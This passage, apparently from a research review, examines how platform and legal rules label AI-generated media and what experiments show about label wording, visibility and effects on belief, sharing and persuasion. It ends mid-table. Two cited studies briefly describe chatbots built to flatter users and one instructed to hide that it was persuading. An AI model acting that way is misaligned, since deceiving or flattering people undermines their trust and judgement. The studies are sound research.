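The code comes with three free icons, one for fully generated content, one for content that AI has modified, and a basic "AI" icon that can carry further information. Deployers may use an equivalent label of their own. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* notes that using the icons does not by itself prove compliance, so a deployer who puts one where nobody notices it could still be breaking the law.

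### What the platforms require

Platform rules cover the private users whom the AI Act leaves out. YouTube, Meta and TikTok all base their labelling requirements on realism, but they define it differently.

YouTube requires uploaders to disclose photorealistic content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered. Its examples include a match between two real tennis players that never happened, a tornado approaching a real city, and footage of a surfer in Maui made for a travel promotion. A video of someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world needs no disclosure. Uploaders must also disclose AI-generated music if it is the main focus of the video, whether or not it sounds realistic.

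YouTube also exempts people who clone their own voices for voice-overs. The Commission lists a newspaper podcast that uses cloned voices of its regular presenters as a deep fake, so a professional YouTuber in the EU may need a label that YouTube does not require. YouTube puts a prominent label on or just below photorealistic videos and mentions other AI use in the expanded description.

Meta says it may require a label on photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio posted to Facebook, Instagram or Threads if it was digitally altered by any means, with or without AI. The requirement does not apply to images, so a faked news photograph gets a label only if the uploader adds one or Meta identifies it as AI-made. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began labelling a wider range of content in May 2024, after its Oversight Board recommended labelling misleading AI-altered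 media instead of removing it.

Meta is stricter about some advertisements. It labels ad images that advertisers create or materially edit with Meta's generative tools, for example by generating a background. The image of the car on the mountain road could therefore carry Meta's label without being a deep fake under EU law.

TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* describes a requirement to label AI content that shows "realistic-appearing scenes or people". In July 2026 the labelling clause in TikTok's Community Guidelines also covered realistic depictions made with ordinary editing, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. TikTok bans AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance, even if it is labelled.

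These rules use "realistic" to mean either that a picture looks like a photograph or that it shows something that could have happened. The flying sphinx may be realistic only in the first sense. YouTube's unicorn example shows that plausibility counts under its rule. Meta refers only to photorealistic video, so a convincing video of the sphinx might need a label. TikTok's wording could support either reading.

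### Rules without a realism trigger

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. These companies must offer users the option of a visible label on images, video and audio, embed an invisible disclosure, and provide a free detection tool. The duties apply without anyone having to decide whether the content looks real. The legislature passed the Act in 2024, and an amendment in October 2025 moved its start date to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duty began to apply.

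China requires much more labelling. Under measures that took effect on 1 September 2025, anyone who posts AI-generated content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, even if the content is unrealistic. AI services must add hidden labels to file metadata. They must also add visible labels to several kinds of output, including cloned voices and generated faces, when these could confuse the public, a condition similar to a realism test.

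Chinese platforms have to check what users post. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If only the uploader says so, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

The table applies each set of rules to the three cases. The platform entries are based on the published wording of the rules, and the companies might decide differently in practice.

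| Rule | Politician's speech (video) | Sphinx over the Eiffel Tower | Real car, AI background |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Label, if made professionally | No label | No label, unless it misleads about the car |
| YouTube | Label | No disclosure required | Probably no disclosure required |
| Meta | Label | Possibly for video, not required for an image | Label on ad images made with Meta's tools |
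| TikTok | Label | Unclear | Probably a label |
| California | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice |
| China | Label | Label | Label |

A person posting in China only has to know whether AI made the content, which is much easier than predicting what an audience will believe. But the Chinese rule, like the EU's, still needs a boundary between routine editing and "AI-generated" content. Because it covers all AI-generated content, it also requires labels on many pictures that would deceive nobody.

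## Choosing what the label says and where it goes

Most rules that require labels leave much of the labels' wording, size and position open, and each platform has its own wording. Experiments show that wording affects what viewers conclude, and that many viewers never notice the label.

### Two experiments on misleading images

The best evidence on wording comes from two experiments that Wittenberg and colleagues ran in late 2023 with Americans from an online panel. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. One of these images appeared to show Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest in New York. Some participants saw the post as it was, and others saw it with a small banner below the image.

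Participants first rated how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information about it. They then answered a series of unrelated questions, which drew their attention away from the label. Finally, they rated how much they believed the post's claim. All the answers were on five-point scales.

The first experiment, in October, had 3,223 participants and 14 posts, and its four labels imitated policy language and labels that platforms already used. The second, in December, had 4,356 participants and 29 posts. It tested the AI notice, the warning that an image "could mislead people", and a label combining the two. It also tested a vaguer notice that the image was "edited or digitally altered", with and without the warning.

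| Label | Change in belief in the claim (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| **October 2023** | |
| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
| "Artificial" | about −0.20 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| "False" | −0.23 |
| All four together | −0.21 |
| **December 2023** | |
| Generated using AI | about −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered | about −0.17 |
| Could mislead people | about −0.21 |
| Edited or altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
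| Generated using AI, and could mislead | −0.34 |
| All five together | −0.25 |

The values marked "about" are calculated from the averages that Wittenberg and colleagues report. The margin of error for each label is roughly ±0.1.

These effects are small. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the labels in the second experiment lowered belief by 0.3 points on average. The average would fall by the same amount if three people in ten moved down one step and the rest did not move. If 30% of the people who saw no label believed the claim, and answers follow a bell curve, the "AI-Generated" label in the first experiment would cut that to about 25%. The combined label in the second experiment, the strongest of the labels, would cut it to about 19%, so most of the believers would still believe the claim.

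The first experiment suggests that warnings lower belief more than notices about origin do. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.13 more than "AI-Generated" did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. "False" lowered it by 0.09 more, which could be due to chance. But in the second experiment, the AI notice alone did about as well as the warning that the image could mislead people, perhaps because that wording is milder than "False" or "Manipulated". Using both worked best, though the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate ones.

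In the second experiment, people also rated the AI notice as more helpful than the "could mislead" warning for understanding whether the content was true. They seem to have treated AI origin as evidence of falsehood. The design included no true posts or authentic photographs, so that inference was always right, but there is evidence that AI labels also lower belief in true posts.

### Belief and sharing

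The labels had less effect on what people said they would do. Across all the labels, stated willingness to share fell by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. The plain AI notice lowered it by only 0.04 and 0.07, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI reduced willingness to share. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that accuracy is only one reason people share things. Someone might share a picture of Joe Biden converting to Buddhism, one of the claims in the experiments, as a joke.

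The contrast between belief and sharing is less firm than it looks. In the first experiment, the confidence interval for the AI notice's effect on sharing ran from −0.15 to 0.08, which includes an effect as large as the one on belief. The sharing figures also come from survey answers rather than observed behaviour. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content under EU law, cites two 2026 studies in which engagement with labelled content declined. Creators who expect to lose viewers have a reason not to declare their use of AI, which is a problem for every labelling system that relies on uploaders to do so.

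### What people take the words to mean

In 2023, Epstein, Fang and colleagues tested which words people connect with which kinds of content. Eastwood reports in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* that they surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each person got one of nine terms and decided whether it applied to each of twenty described items. The items varied in how they were made and whether they could mislead, and included a family photo from which software had removed strangers in the background.

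People applied "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most consistently to content made with AI, misleading or not. They applied "deepfake" and "manipulated" to misleading content, whether or not AI was involved. "Synthetic", "edited" and "not real" matched neither category well. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" therefore shifted its use from misleading content to content made with AI. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest in a 2023 policy brief that mentioning AI leads people to think about how the content was made and overlook its other features.

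The EU AI Act's definition of "deep fake" includes content made with no intent to deceive. If a company following the Act used that term in its label, most readers would think the video was meant to trick them. "AI-generated" is the safer wording.

Labels also need to be tested in each language they will appear in, because a translated term can have different associations. Chinese speakers associated the term for "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese associated it with automation.

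### Ten designs

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people in August 2024. The designs varied in the tone of the words, the icon and colour, the position, and the amount of detail. Everyone judged the same eight images of people, half political and half from entertainment. One group saw no labels, and each of the other ten groups saw one design on all eight images.

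All the labels made people more likely to believe that an image was AI-generated or edited. People's trust in the label depended on its design. The labels did not significantly change whether people said they would like, comment on or share the posts.

Four of the eight images were real but were also labeled as AI, so the experiment shows that people follow labels, even wrong ones. It cannot show that labels help people tell AI images from real ones, because someone who believed every label would have called all eight images AI. The experiment is also weak evidence that labels don't affect engagement. With about 83 people in each group, it could easily have missed effects as small as those in the 2023 experiments.

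More detailed labels seem to do little harm. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports that people found more detailed labels on AI images more transparent and engaged with the images just as much. The importance of an image's subject mattered more than the label's detail. People trusted low-stakes images more and engaged with them more.

### Labels that hedge

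A detector usually produces a probability, and a platform that wants its label to reflect this may write "suspected AI-generated", as Chinese platforms have to. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared hedged labels with clear ones and with no label, in two online experiments that imitated the video platforms Bilibili and TikTok. The 760 participants were more inclined to avoid content with a hedged label than content with a clear label or none.

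Gong and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. The video looks real, the label casts doubt on it, and the viewer can't easily tell which is right, so scrolling on is the quickest relief. A clear label lets the viewer classify the video as AI and keep watching. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments varied the labels, not the discomfort, so the pattern could have other causes. For example, viewers may see less point in watching a video of unknown origin.

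The finding matters most for real footage that a detector has flagged by mistake. A "suspected AI" label on a real video of an attack would drive away some of the people who should see it. An "AI-generated" label would be worse, because it would be false. When a detector's result is the platform's only evidence, it may be better to check further before labelling anything.

Meta's labels became vaguer for a different reason. It first marked posts "Made with AI", and users soon complained that the label punished trivial edits. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* gives the example of people who had used an AI tool only to expand a photograph's background. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and suggested that it would consider the amount of AI editing.

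An experiment with news headlines helps to explain the complaints, though it tested text, not images. Altay and colleagues found that readers became sceptical of headlines labelled "AI-generated" when the term was left undefined, or when it was defined as AI choosing the topic and writing the whole article. Readers did not become sceptical when it was defined as AI improving the style. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* reports the researchers' conclusion that people assume AI did everything. If viewers read picture labels the same way, they would have assumed that a photographer who extended a strip of sky had invented the whole scene.

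"AI info" avoids that false impression by conveying very little. Gamage and colleagues note that it does not specify whether someone edited the content or created it from nothing. The EU's separate icons for generated and modified content are more informative. But neither approach separates harmless edits from harmful ones, because the amount of AI in a picture or clip is a poor guide to how misleading it is. Tech Policy Press gives the hypothetical example of a Biden deepfake in which AI supplied only one word, a profanity.

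### Whether people see the label

The clearest figure on whether people notice labels comes from a study of AI-written text. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König and colleagues gave 774 people in Germany a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. Half of the versions included the sentence "This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". According to Hedrih's *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (2026), only about 42% of the people who read those versions later recalled that the text had mentioned a source. Of that group, 85% correctly named ChatGPT or AI, so about 35% of everyone given a labelled text remembered that it was attributed to AI.

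Some of the others may have read the sentence and forgotten it, because the question came after they had rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message about it. For a disclosure rule, it hardly matters whether they missed the sentence or forgot it. Across both versions, only 17 of the 569 people who wrote a message mentioned that AI was the source, so the messages would rarely have told their recipients.

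The label did not significantly change how trustworthy, interesting or understandable people found the text. But most of the labelled group did not notice the label, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a label affects people who do. Readers who noticed it were somewhat less willing to share the information, but they also tended to be better educated and to know more about nutrition, which could explain the difference.

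The same dilution applies to pictures. Some participants in the 2023 experiments said they missed the banner at first glance, although they were looking at a single post. If half of the participants missed it, the effect on those who read it was about twice the average in the table. Gamage and colleagues excluded people who failed a question about the label's content, so their results show how labels affect people who have seen them. This is the right way to compare wordings, but it overstates the effect labels would have in a feed.

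*Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025) tested labels in a setting much closer to a real feed. Its 2,472 Canadian participants installed a browser extension that rebuilt the first fifty posts of their own Facebook feeds and added two AI-generated posts, then scrolled as they normally would. One group saw the AI-generated posts without labels, another saw a small notice at the top of each, and a third had to dismiss a full-screen warning covering each one.

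| | No label | Full-screen cover |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered seeing the first AI post | 46% | 39% |
| Remembered seeing the second AI post | 67% | 43% |
| Thought the labelling was effective | 39% | 60% |

The small notice had no significant effect on how many people remembered the posts. Among people who had seen it, 39% rated the labelling effective, the same share as among people who had seen no label. The question is therefore a rough measure, but the full-screen cover's 21-point lead is too large to dismiss.

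Neither kind of label changed whether people believed the posts or would share them. Lockhart and Tessono conclude that small labels are functionally no different from having no label. The data probably rule out a large effect, but the researchers could compare only people who remembered the posts, and there were too few of them to rule out an effect as large as that of "AI-Generated" in the first 2023 experiment. People who click through a warning may also differ from those who scroll past it, which makes the result for belief in covered posts harder to interpret.

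A more visible label also takes attention from the picture. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of thirty people as they looked at faces for four seconds each. Some faces had a label in the bottom right corner, a position that Gamage and colleagues recommend as a balance between visibility and interference. Reading it meant looking away from the middle of the face. When there was a label, people's gaze rested on more points, for less time on each, but they did not look at the picture for longer overall. The participants sat with their chins on a rest and knew they would have to judge each face, so the experiment does not show whether someone scrolling through a feed would see the label.

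### Informing or warning

A notice about origin is much easier to apply at scale, because nobody has to decide whether a post is true. It also works as intended. In both 2023 experiments, people rated the labels that named AI as the most helpful for understanding how the content was made. The plain notice hardly changed people's stated willingness to share, so it may do little harm to the maker of a harmless AI picture, though newer studies of engagement suggest otherwise.

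The weakness of this approach is that viewers take a notice about how something was made as evidence of whether it is true. In the survey on the nine terms, people said that both wording about AI and wording about deceit would make them less confident that the events shown took place. Yet CASA's *AI labels in practice*, a summary of the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, reports that labels did not make participants pay more attention to whether the claims were accurate.

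A warning addresses deception directly, and in the first 2023 experiment it reduced both belief and stated sharing. But someone has to establish that each post is misleading, and wrongly labeling a true report "False" does more damage than a mistaken note about editing. A vaguer warning avoids that verdict, but "could mislead people" lowered belief no more than the AI notice did.

A platform can put "AI-generated" on all the synthetic media its rule covers and add a specific warning when a fact-checker finds a post false. The combined label had the largest effect of any in the two experiments. Incomplete labeling remains a problem because unlabeled posts may gain credibility, a possibility that Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan set out to test.

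Warnings may also stay effective longer if platforms use them rarely. The 2023 policy brief raises the possibility that people will stop noticing labels, as they have with banner advertisements, and putting the same notice on every retouched holiday photograph would probably speed this up. The full-screen cover is also better used sparingly. It kept some people from seeing the Canadian posts at all, which is reasonable for a fabricated report of an attack but not for an AI painting of a cat.

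## What a label does to belief in the labelled item

Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels only on misleading posts, so they could not tell whether a label helps people separate true claims from false ones or only makes them doubt any post that carries it. Answering that question requires labelling true posts too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did this with images, and theirs is the best test so far of how the words "AI-Generated" affect belief.

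### Better judgement or blanket doubt

Their 1,354 participants, about half from the United States and half from the European Union, all judged the same 24 social media posts. The posts paired an AI or human-made image with a true or false claim, with six posts for each combination. For each post, people said whether they believed the claim, yes or no, and how confident they were. The posts came mostly from fact-checking sites, which had too few true claims with AI images, so the researchers took AI images from false posts and rewrote the captions to make the claims true.

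One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of all twelve AI images and no other images. For a third group, the labelling was wrong on eight of the 24 posts. Four AI images had no label, and four human-made images had one.

The researchers set out three rival accounts of what labels might do. In the first and most hopeful, seeing labels reminds people that posts can mislead, so they judge every post more carefully, labelled or not. In the second, they take this extra care only with labelled posts. In the third, they take no extra care and simply treat a label as a sign that the claim is false and a missing label as a sign that it is true.

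Sensitivity, *d′*, helps to separate these accounts. The formula is the same as before, but here *H* is the share of true claims a person believes and *FA* is the share of false claims the person believes. So *d′* now measures how well people tell true claims from false ones, not AI images from real ones.

If labels make people more careful, people should believe more true claims, fewer false ones, or both, and *d′* should rise. If people merely rely on the label, they believe fewer labelled claims, true or false, so *H* and *FA* fall together and *d′* stays about the same. On unlabelled posts, *H* and *FA* rise together, and *d′* again stays about the same. Someone who relies on labels will therefore reject more false claims with AI images without being any better at telling true claims from false ones.

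The table gives the share of claims that a typical participant believed, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. The values could be off by a percentage point or two. Each row uses different posts, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

| | No labels | Correct labels | Some labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image, true claim | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| AI image, false claim | 16% | 12% | 16% |
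| Human-made image, true claim | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| Human-made image, false claim | 28% | 32% | 31% |

Correct labels cut the odds of believing a claim with an AI image by roughly 30%, whether the claim was true or false. The *d′* for these posts works out to about 0.86 both without labels and with correct ones, as expected if people rely on the labels.

Formal tests confirmed that the two groups that saw labels were more accurate than the group that saw none on false claims with AI images, and less accurate on true claims with AI images. They were also less accurate on false claims with human-made images, even though those posts were unlabelled. Their accuracy on true claims with human-made images did not change. Over all the posts, *d′* was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That drop is tiny and only just significant (*p* = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse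 at judging claims. But *d′* did not rise, contrary to both accounts in which people take more care. Labels did not change people's confidence either.

The benefit was small even where labels worked as intended. In the raw data, people correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with a labelled AI image and 82.1% of those with an unlabelled one.

#### When a label does more good than harm

Correct labels lowered belief in false claims by about four points and belief in true claims by about eight. At those rates, labelling a set of AI images prevents more mistakes than it causes only if more than roughly two-thirds of the claims they illustrate are false. That may be true of images that fact-checkers have picked out, but probably not of all the AI images that a disclosure rule covers.

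This balance depends on how trusting people are to begin with, and these participants were very suspicious. The researchers had told them that the task was to identify false claims, and they believed only about 40% of the true ones. Their belief in false claims was already so low that labels could reduce it only a little. If people started out believing 70% of true claims and 50% of false ones, the same 30% cut in the odds would lower belief in true claims by about eight points and in false claims by about nine. Labels would then do more good than harm even if slightly fewer than half of the claims were false. Some of the suspicion may be normal, though. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 67 papers in which people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news.

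The rewritten captions are another reason for caution. An AI image made to support a false story may look odd beside a true one, so a label confirming that the image is synthetic could make people more likely to doubt the true claim. If a newspaper had commissioned the image for a true story, the label might reduce belief in it less.

#### Wrong labels

When some labels were wrong, belief in claims with AI images moved back toward its level without labels. Most of the drop in belief in false claims disappeared, because a third of the AI images illustrating them no longer had a label. Wrong labels on human-made images had no significant effect, but each participant saw only four of them, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers conclude that people used the labels as a guide to truth whether or not the labels were right. Sensitivity was the same in both labelled groups,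 which fits this conclusion, since even correct labels gave no information about whether a claim was true.

About 76% of participants still wanted to see the labels on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had influenced their answers. Yet in the group that saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images and 49% thought some human-made images had been labelled by mistake. The wording of the questions may have suggested those answers. Still, people who used the labels as a shortcut for judging what was true did not think them especially reliable.

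### Labels on headlines and articles

The other experiments that put AI labels on accurate content as well as false or neutral content mostly used text. Their evidence about images and video is indirect, but they include comparisons the image experiment lacked.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw sixteen news headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. For each story, participants saw either a human-written headline or one written by ChatGPT. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the other half rated how willing they would be to share them, both on six-point scales. The second experiment showed that readers assume headlines labeled as AI-generated were written entirely by AI.

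An AI label on AI-written headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, with similar drops for true and false headlines. Participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, so the label's effect was about a sixth of that difference. Willingness to share fell by 0.12 points, which could be due to chance.

For another group, Altay and Gilardi labelled the false headlines "False". Averaged over accuracy and sharing, this label lowered ratings by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for the AI label. So readers took "AI-generated" as a mild reason for doubt, not as a synonym for "false", and the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines equally. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false, not just as AI-generated.

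Their experiment also included a clearer test of wrong labels. Headlines by human journalists that were wrongly labelled as AI lost between 0.12 and 0.20 points, depending on which unlabelled headlines they are compared with. Correctly labelled AI-written headlines lost about as much.

The second experiment replicated the main result, with perceived accuracy falling by 0.12 points. It also tested a case between light editing and full automation, in which the label told readers that a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources, and that AI had written only a first draft. This label had no reliable effect. Labels that specify how much AI did may therefore cast less doubt on accurate content, although the experiment did not include partly edited pictures.

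#### A sample of the whole population

Most of these experiments recruit from online panels that people join voluntarily, and those people probably know more about AI than most. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a panel recruited from randomly sampled addresses, with 3,861 participants aged 16 and over in Great Britain. In mid-2024, each participant read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page with a picture. For half of the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report.

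The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. The drop in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment was almost the same, at 4.2% of the range, so the finding does not seem to depend on who joins online panels. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by about 3% of its range. Support for the policy and general concern about misinformation did not change measurably.

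Wang and colleagues also gave a random half of the participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. They expected this to make readers harsher on the labelled article, but the penalty was smaller with the explanation (about 0.08 points, judging by the reported figures) than without it (about 0.24). Perhaps people penalise AI partly because it is unfamiliar, in which case the effect of labels should have weakened since 2024 as people got used to AI. But this is one unexpected result among many tests, and it needs to be replicated.

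#### Science posts on Weibo

In the experiments so far, AI labels made both true and false items less credible. An experiment published in 2026, with 433 people on a Chinese survey platform, had a different result. Participants rated eight popular-science posts that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated debunked rumours about food and health. Some posts carried a randomly assigned red notice that AI had generated the content.

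The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. If that is right, the labels made true and false posts harder to tell apart. The researchers suggest that readers saw AI as objective, which made false claims that sounded factual more believable, but also as cold, which made accurate explanations less convincing. They add that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West.

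A simpler explanation may be that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had used a trial run to pick accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so greater uncertainty would pull both groups toward the middle of the scale, even if readers had no special belief about AI. Either way, eight posts on two topics are weak evidence that AI labels make falsehoods more believable in general.

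### Belief and influence

People can doubt a message and still be influenced by it. Lawmakers who worry about elections care at least as much about whether a post changes people's opinions or decisions as about how accurate people rate it. The evidence on political persuasion again comes mainly from text.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, asked 1,601 Americans for their opinion on a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read an AI-written argument for it and gave their opinion again. Some were told that an "expert AI model" wrote the argument, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

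The arguments moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Arguments labelled as AI-generated moved it 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones. The confidence interval runs from −1.73 to 1.96, so the data rule out the label removing more than about a sixth of the effect. The label did not significantly change ratings of the arguments' accuracy or willingness to share them either. Older participants, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

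Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the EU's own label design in July 2026 on a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. In conversations with 1,500 British adults, the chatbot shifted opinion by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, and the researchers could rule out any meaningful difference. The shift fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

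*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for plain notices. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to agree with them. A notice that they were talking to AI had no effect. Stronger warnings about flattery made people see the chatbot as less objective, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them.

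#### Confessions that never happened

A fabricated video, unlike an argument, presents its content as evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) examines whether such a video still sways people after they learn that it is fake. In the first two experiments, American participants watched what appeared to be secret footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The official was fictional, and the video was a deepfake made by swapping one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A comparison group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

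Afterwards, people rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". In the second experiment, which had 275 participants, the average rating was −0.29 in the comparison group, 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who saw it after the specific warning. The warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect.

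The researchers also asked people to explain their ratings. The next table shows the share who thought Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason, which was 10% in the comparison group.

| | Deepfake | Real video of the same script |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Warning that this video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

Some people ignored the warning because they did not believe it, but others believed it and still relied on the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning said they thought the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. The deepfake also made people think him less suitable for public office. A third experiment used 223 British participants and a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating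 a burger. Of the people who saw this video with a warning and accepted that it was fake, half still relied on it.

A false warning on a genuine confession cut the share of people who relied on the confession from about 90% to 66% (bottom right-hand cell of the table). The general warning lowered ratings of guilt for the real video as well as the fake one, even though it did not make people any more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using general warnings.

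It is hard to judge how far these results apply outside the laboratory. John Carter does not exist, so there is no fact about his guilt, and participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they were supposed to follow. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. The people who "knew" the video was fake may also have been more reasonable than they seem, because someone who answers that a video is *maybe* a deepfake can reasonably give it some weight as evidence. The groups were also small, with 34 to 40 people seeing each combination of video and warning in the second experiment.

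Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, dealt with the last problem by recruiting 1,250 British people for each of two experiments. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness naming a local politician as the driver. The warning before the video described its origin and added that the content was "likely to be false". The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt in both experiments, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had only read about the crash.

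In their second experiment, Spearing and colleagues also introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even the warning and the bad character reference together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The researchers suggest that people keep using a discredited account when they have nothing to put in its place, and the story offered no other suspect. If so, a platform that knows what really happened should include that in the label, as well as discrediting the video.

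### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different outcomes. In the study by Wang and colleagues, labelling an article lowered its perceived accuracy but left support for a basic income unchanged. Asking for an accuracy rating right after showing a label may encourage people to use the label as evidence, whereas opinions about the policy depend on much more than one article. This comparison is limited because participants gave no opinion before reading. If the article persuaded no one in the first place, the label had no influence to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues did measure opinions before and after reading, and found that labelled messages still persuaded people.

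The question asked cannot explain everything, because Gallegos and colleagues found no drop in perceived accuracy either. Their label may be part of the reason, since calling the source an "expert AI model" also recommends it. In addition, each participant read only one message, so they had no differently labelled message to compare it with. Altay and Gilardi describe an earlier experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of human-written headlines by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw both AI and human labels. Mitrevska and colleagues recount a study of Airbnb profiles in which people trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less only if they thought the set mixed human and AI authors. An AI label seems to reduce an item's credibility more when people can compare it with other items, as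 they can in a feed.

The medium probably matters too. An argument for paying college athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, so learning that AI wrote it gives a reader little reason to reject it. A recorded confession is evidence only because a real person said those words on camera, so a viewer who learns that it is fake no longer has any reason to believe it. A news picture usually falls somewhere between, because the claim in the caption can be true even if the picture is synthetic. The effects of labels followed the same order. Labels had no measurable effect for the policy arguments, cut the odds of believing claims beside AI images by about 30%, and removed most but not all of the deepfake confession's effect. But the labels also differed in wording and prominence, and none of these experiments put the same label on the same claim in different media, so the differences can't be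 attributed to the medium alone.

Most people noticed the labels that failed, so inattention does not explain the failures. In the chatbot study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 97.8% of people correctly recalled the label that made no difference. In the study of policy messages by Gallegos and colleagues, 92% of participants believed what the label told them about the author. The chatbot's label probably failed because it was redundant: 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one that saw no label, knew that they had been talking to AI. Redundancy does not explain the result for the policy messages, since only 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that AI had written them.

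Whether people notice a label matters more for the effects that researchers did find. Wang and colleagues put their label at the end of the article, where some readers may never have looked, so perceived accuracy could have dropped by more than the average among those who read it. Spearing and colleagues, by contrast, showed their deepfake warnings alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video started, and they point out that real warnings are often subtle and may go unnoticed. A small notice in the corner of an autoplaying video would almost certainly remove less of a deepfake's influence than the 60% removed in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment.

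## What labelling some items does to the rest

A label on one post can change how people judge the posts around it. Someone who knows that a platform marks AI images may take an unmarked image to be a real recording, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. The related implied truth effect, found earlier in fact-checking research, is that warnings on some false headlines make people believe the unmarked ones more. The two effects can occur together, as in an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues where correct AI labels made people slightly more likely to believe false claims beside unlabelled, human-made images.

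### A missing label as evidence

Suppose a feed contains 100 images, 20 of them AI-generated, and the platform never labels a real photograph as AI-generated. If it labels 18 of the 20 AI images, 82 images have no label, and two of those are AI-generated. A viewer who takes every unlabelled image to be real will misjudge about 2% of them, compared with 20% in a feed with no labels. If the platform labels two of the 20, then 18 of the 98 unlabelled images are AI-generated, and the viewer will misjudge about 18% of them.

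Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *q* is the coverage, the share of AI images that carry a label, then

odds that an unlabelled image is AI = (1 − *q*) × odds that any image is AI.

In this feed, the odds that any image is synthetic are 1 to 4. Labelling 90% of the synthetic images cuts the odds for an unlabelled image to 1 to 40, but labelling 10% cuts them only to about 1 to 4.4.

| Coverage | Unlabelled images | AI images among them | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI |
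|---|---|---|---|
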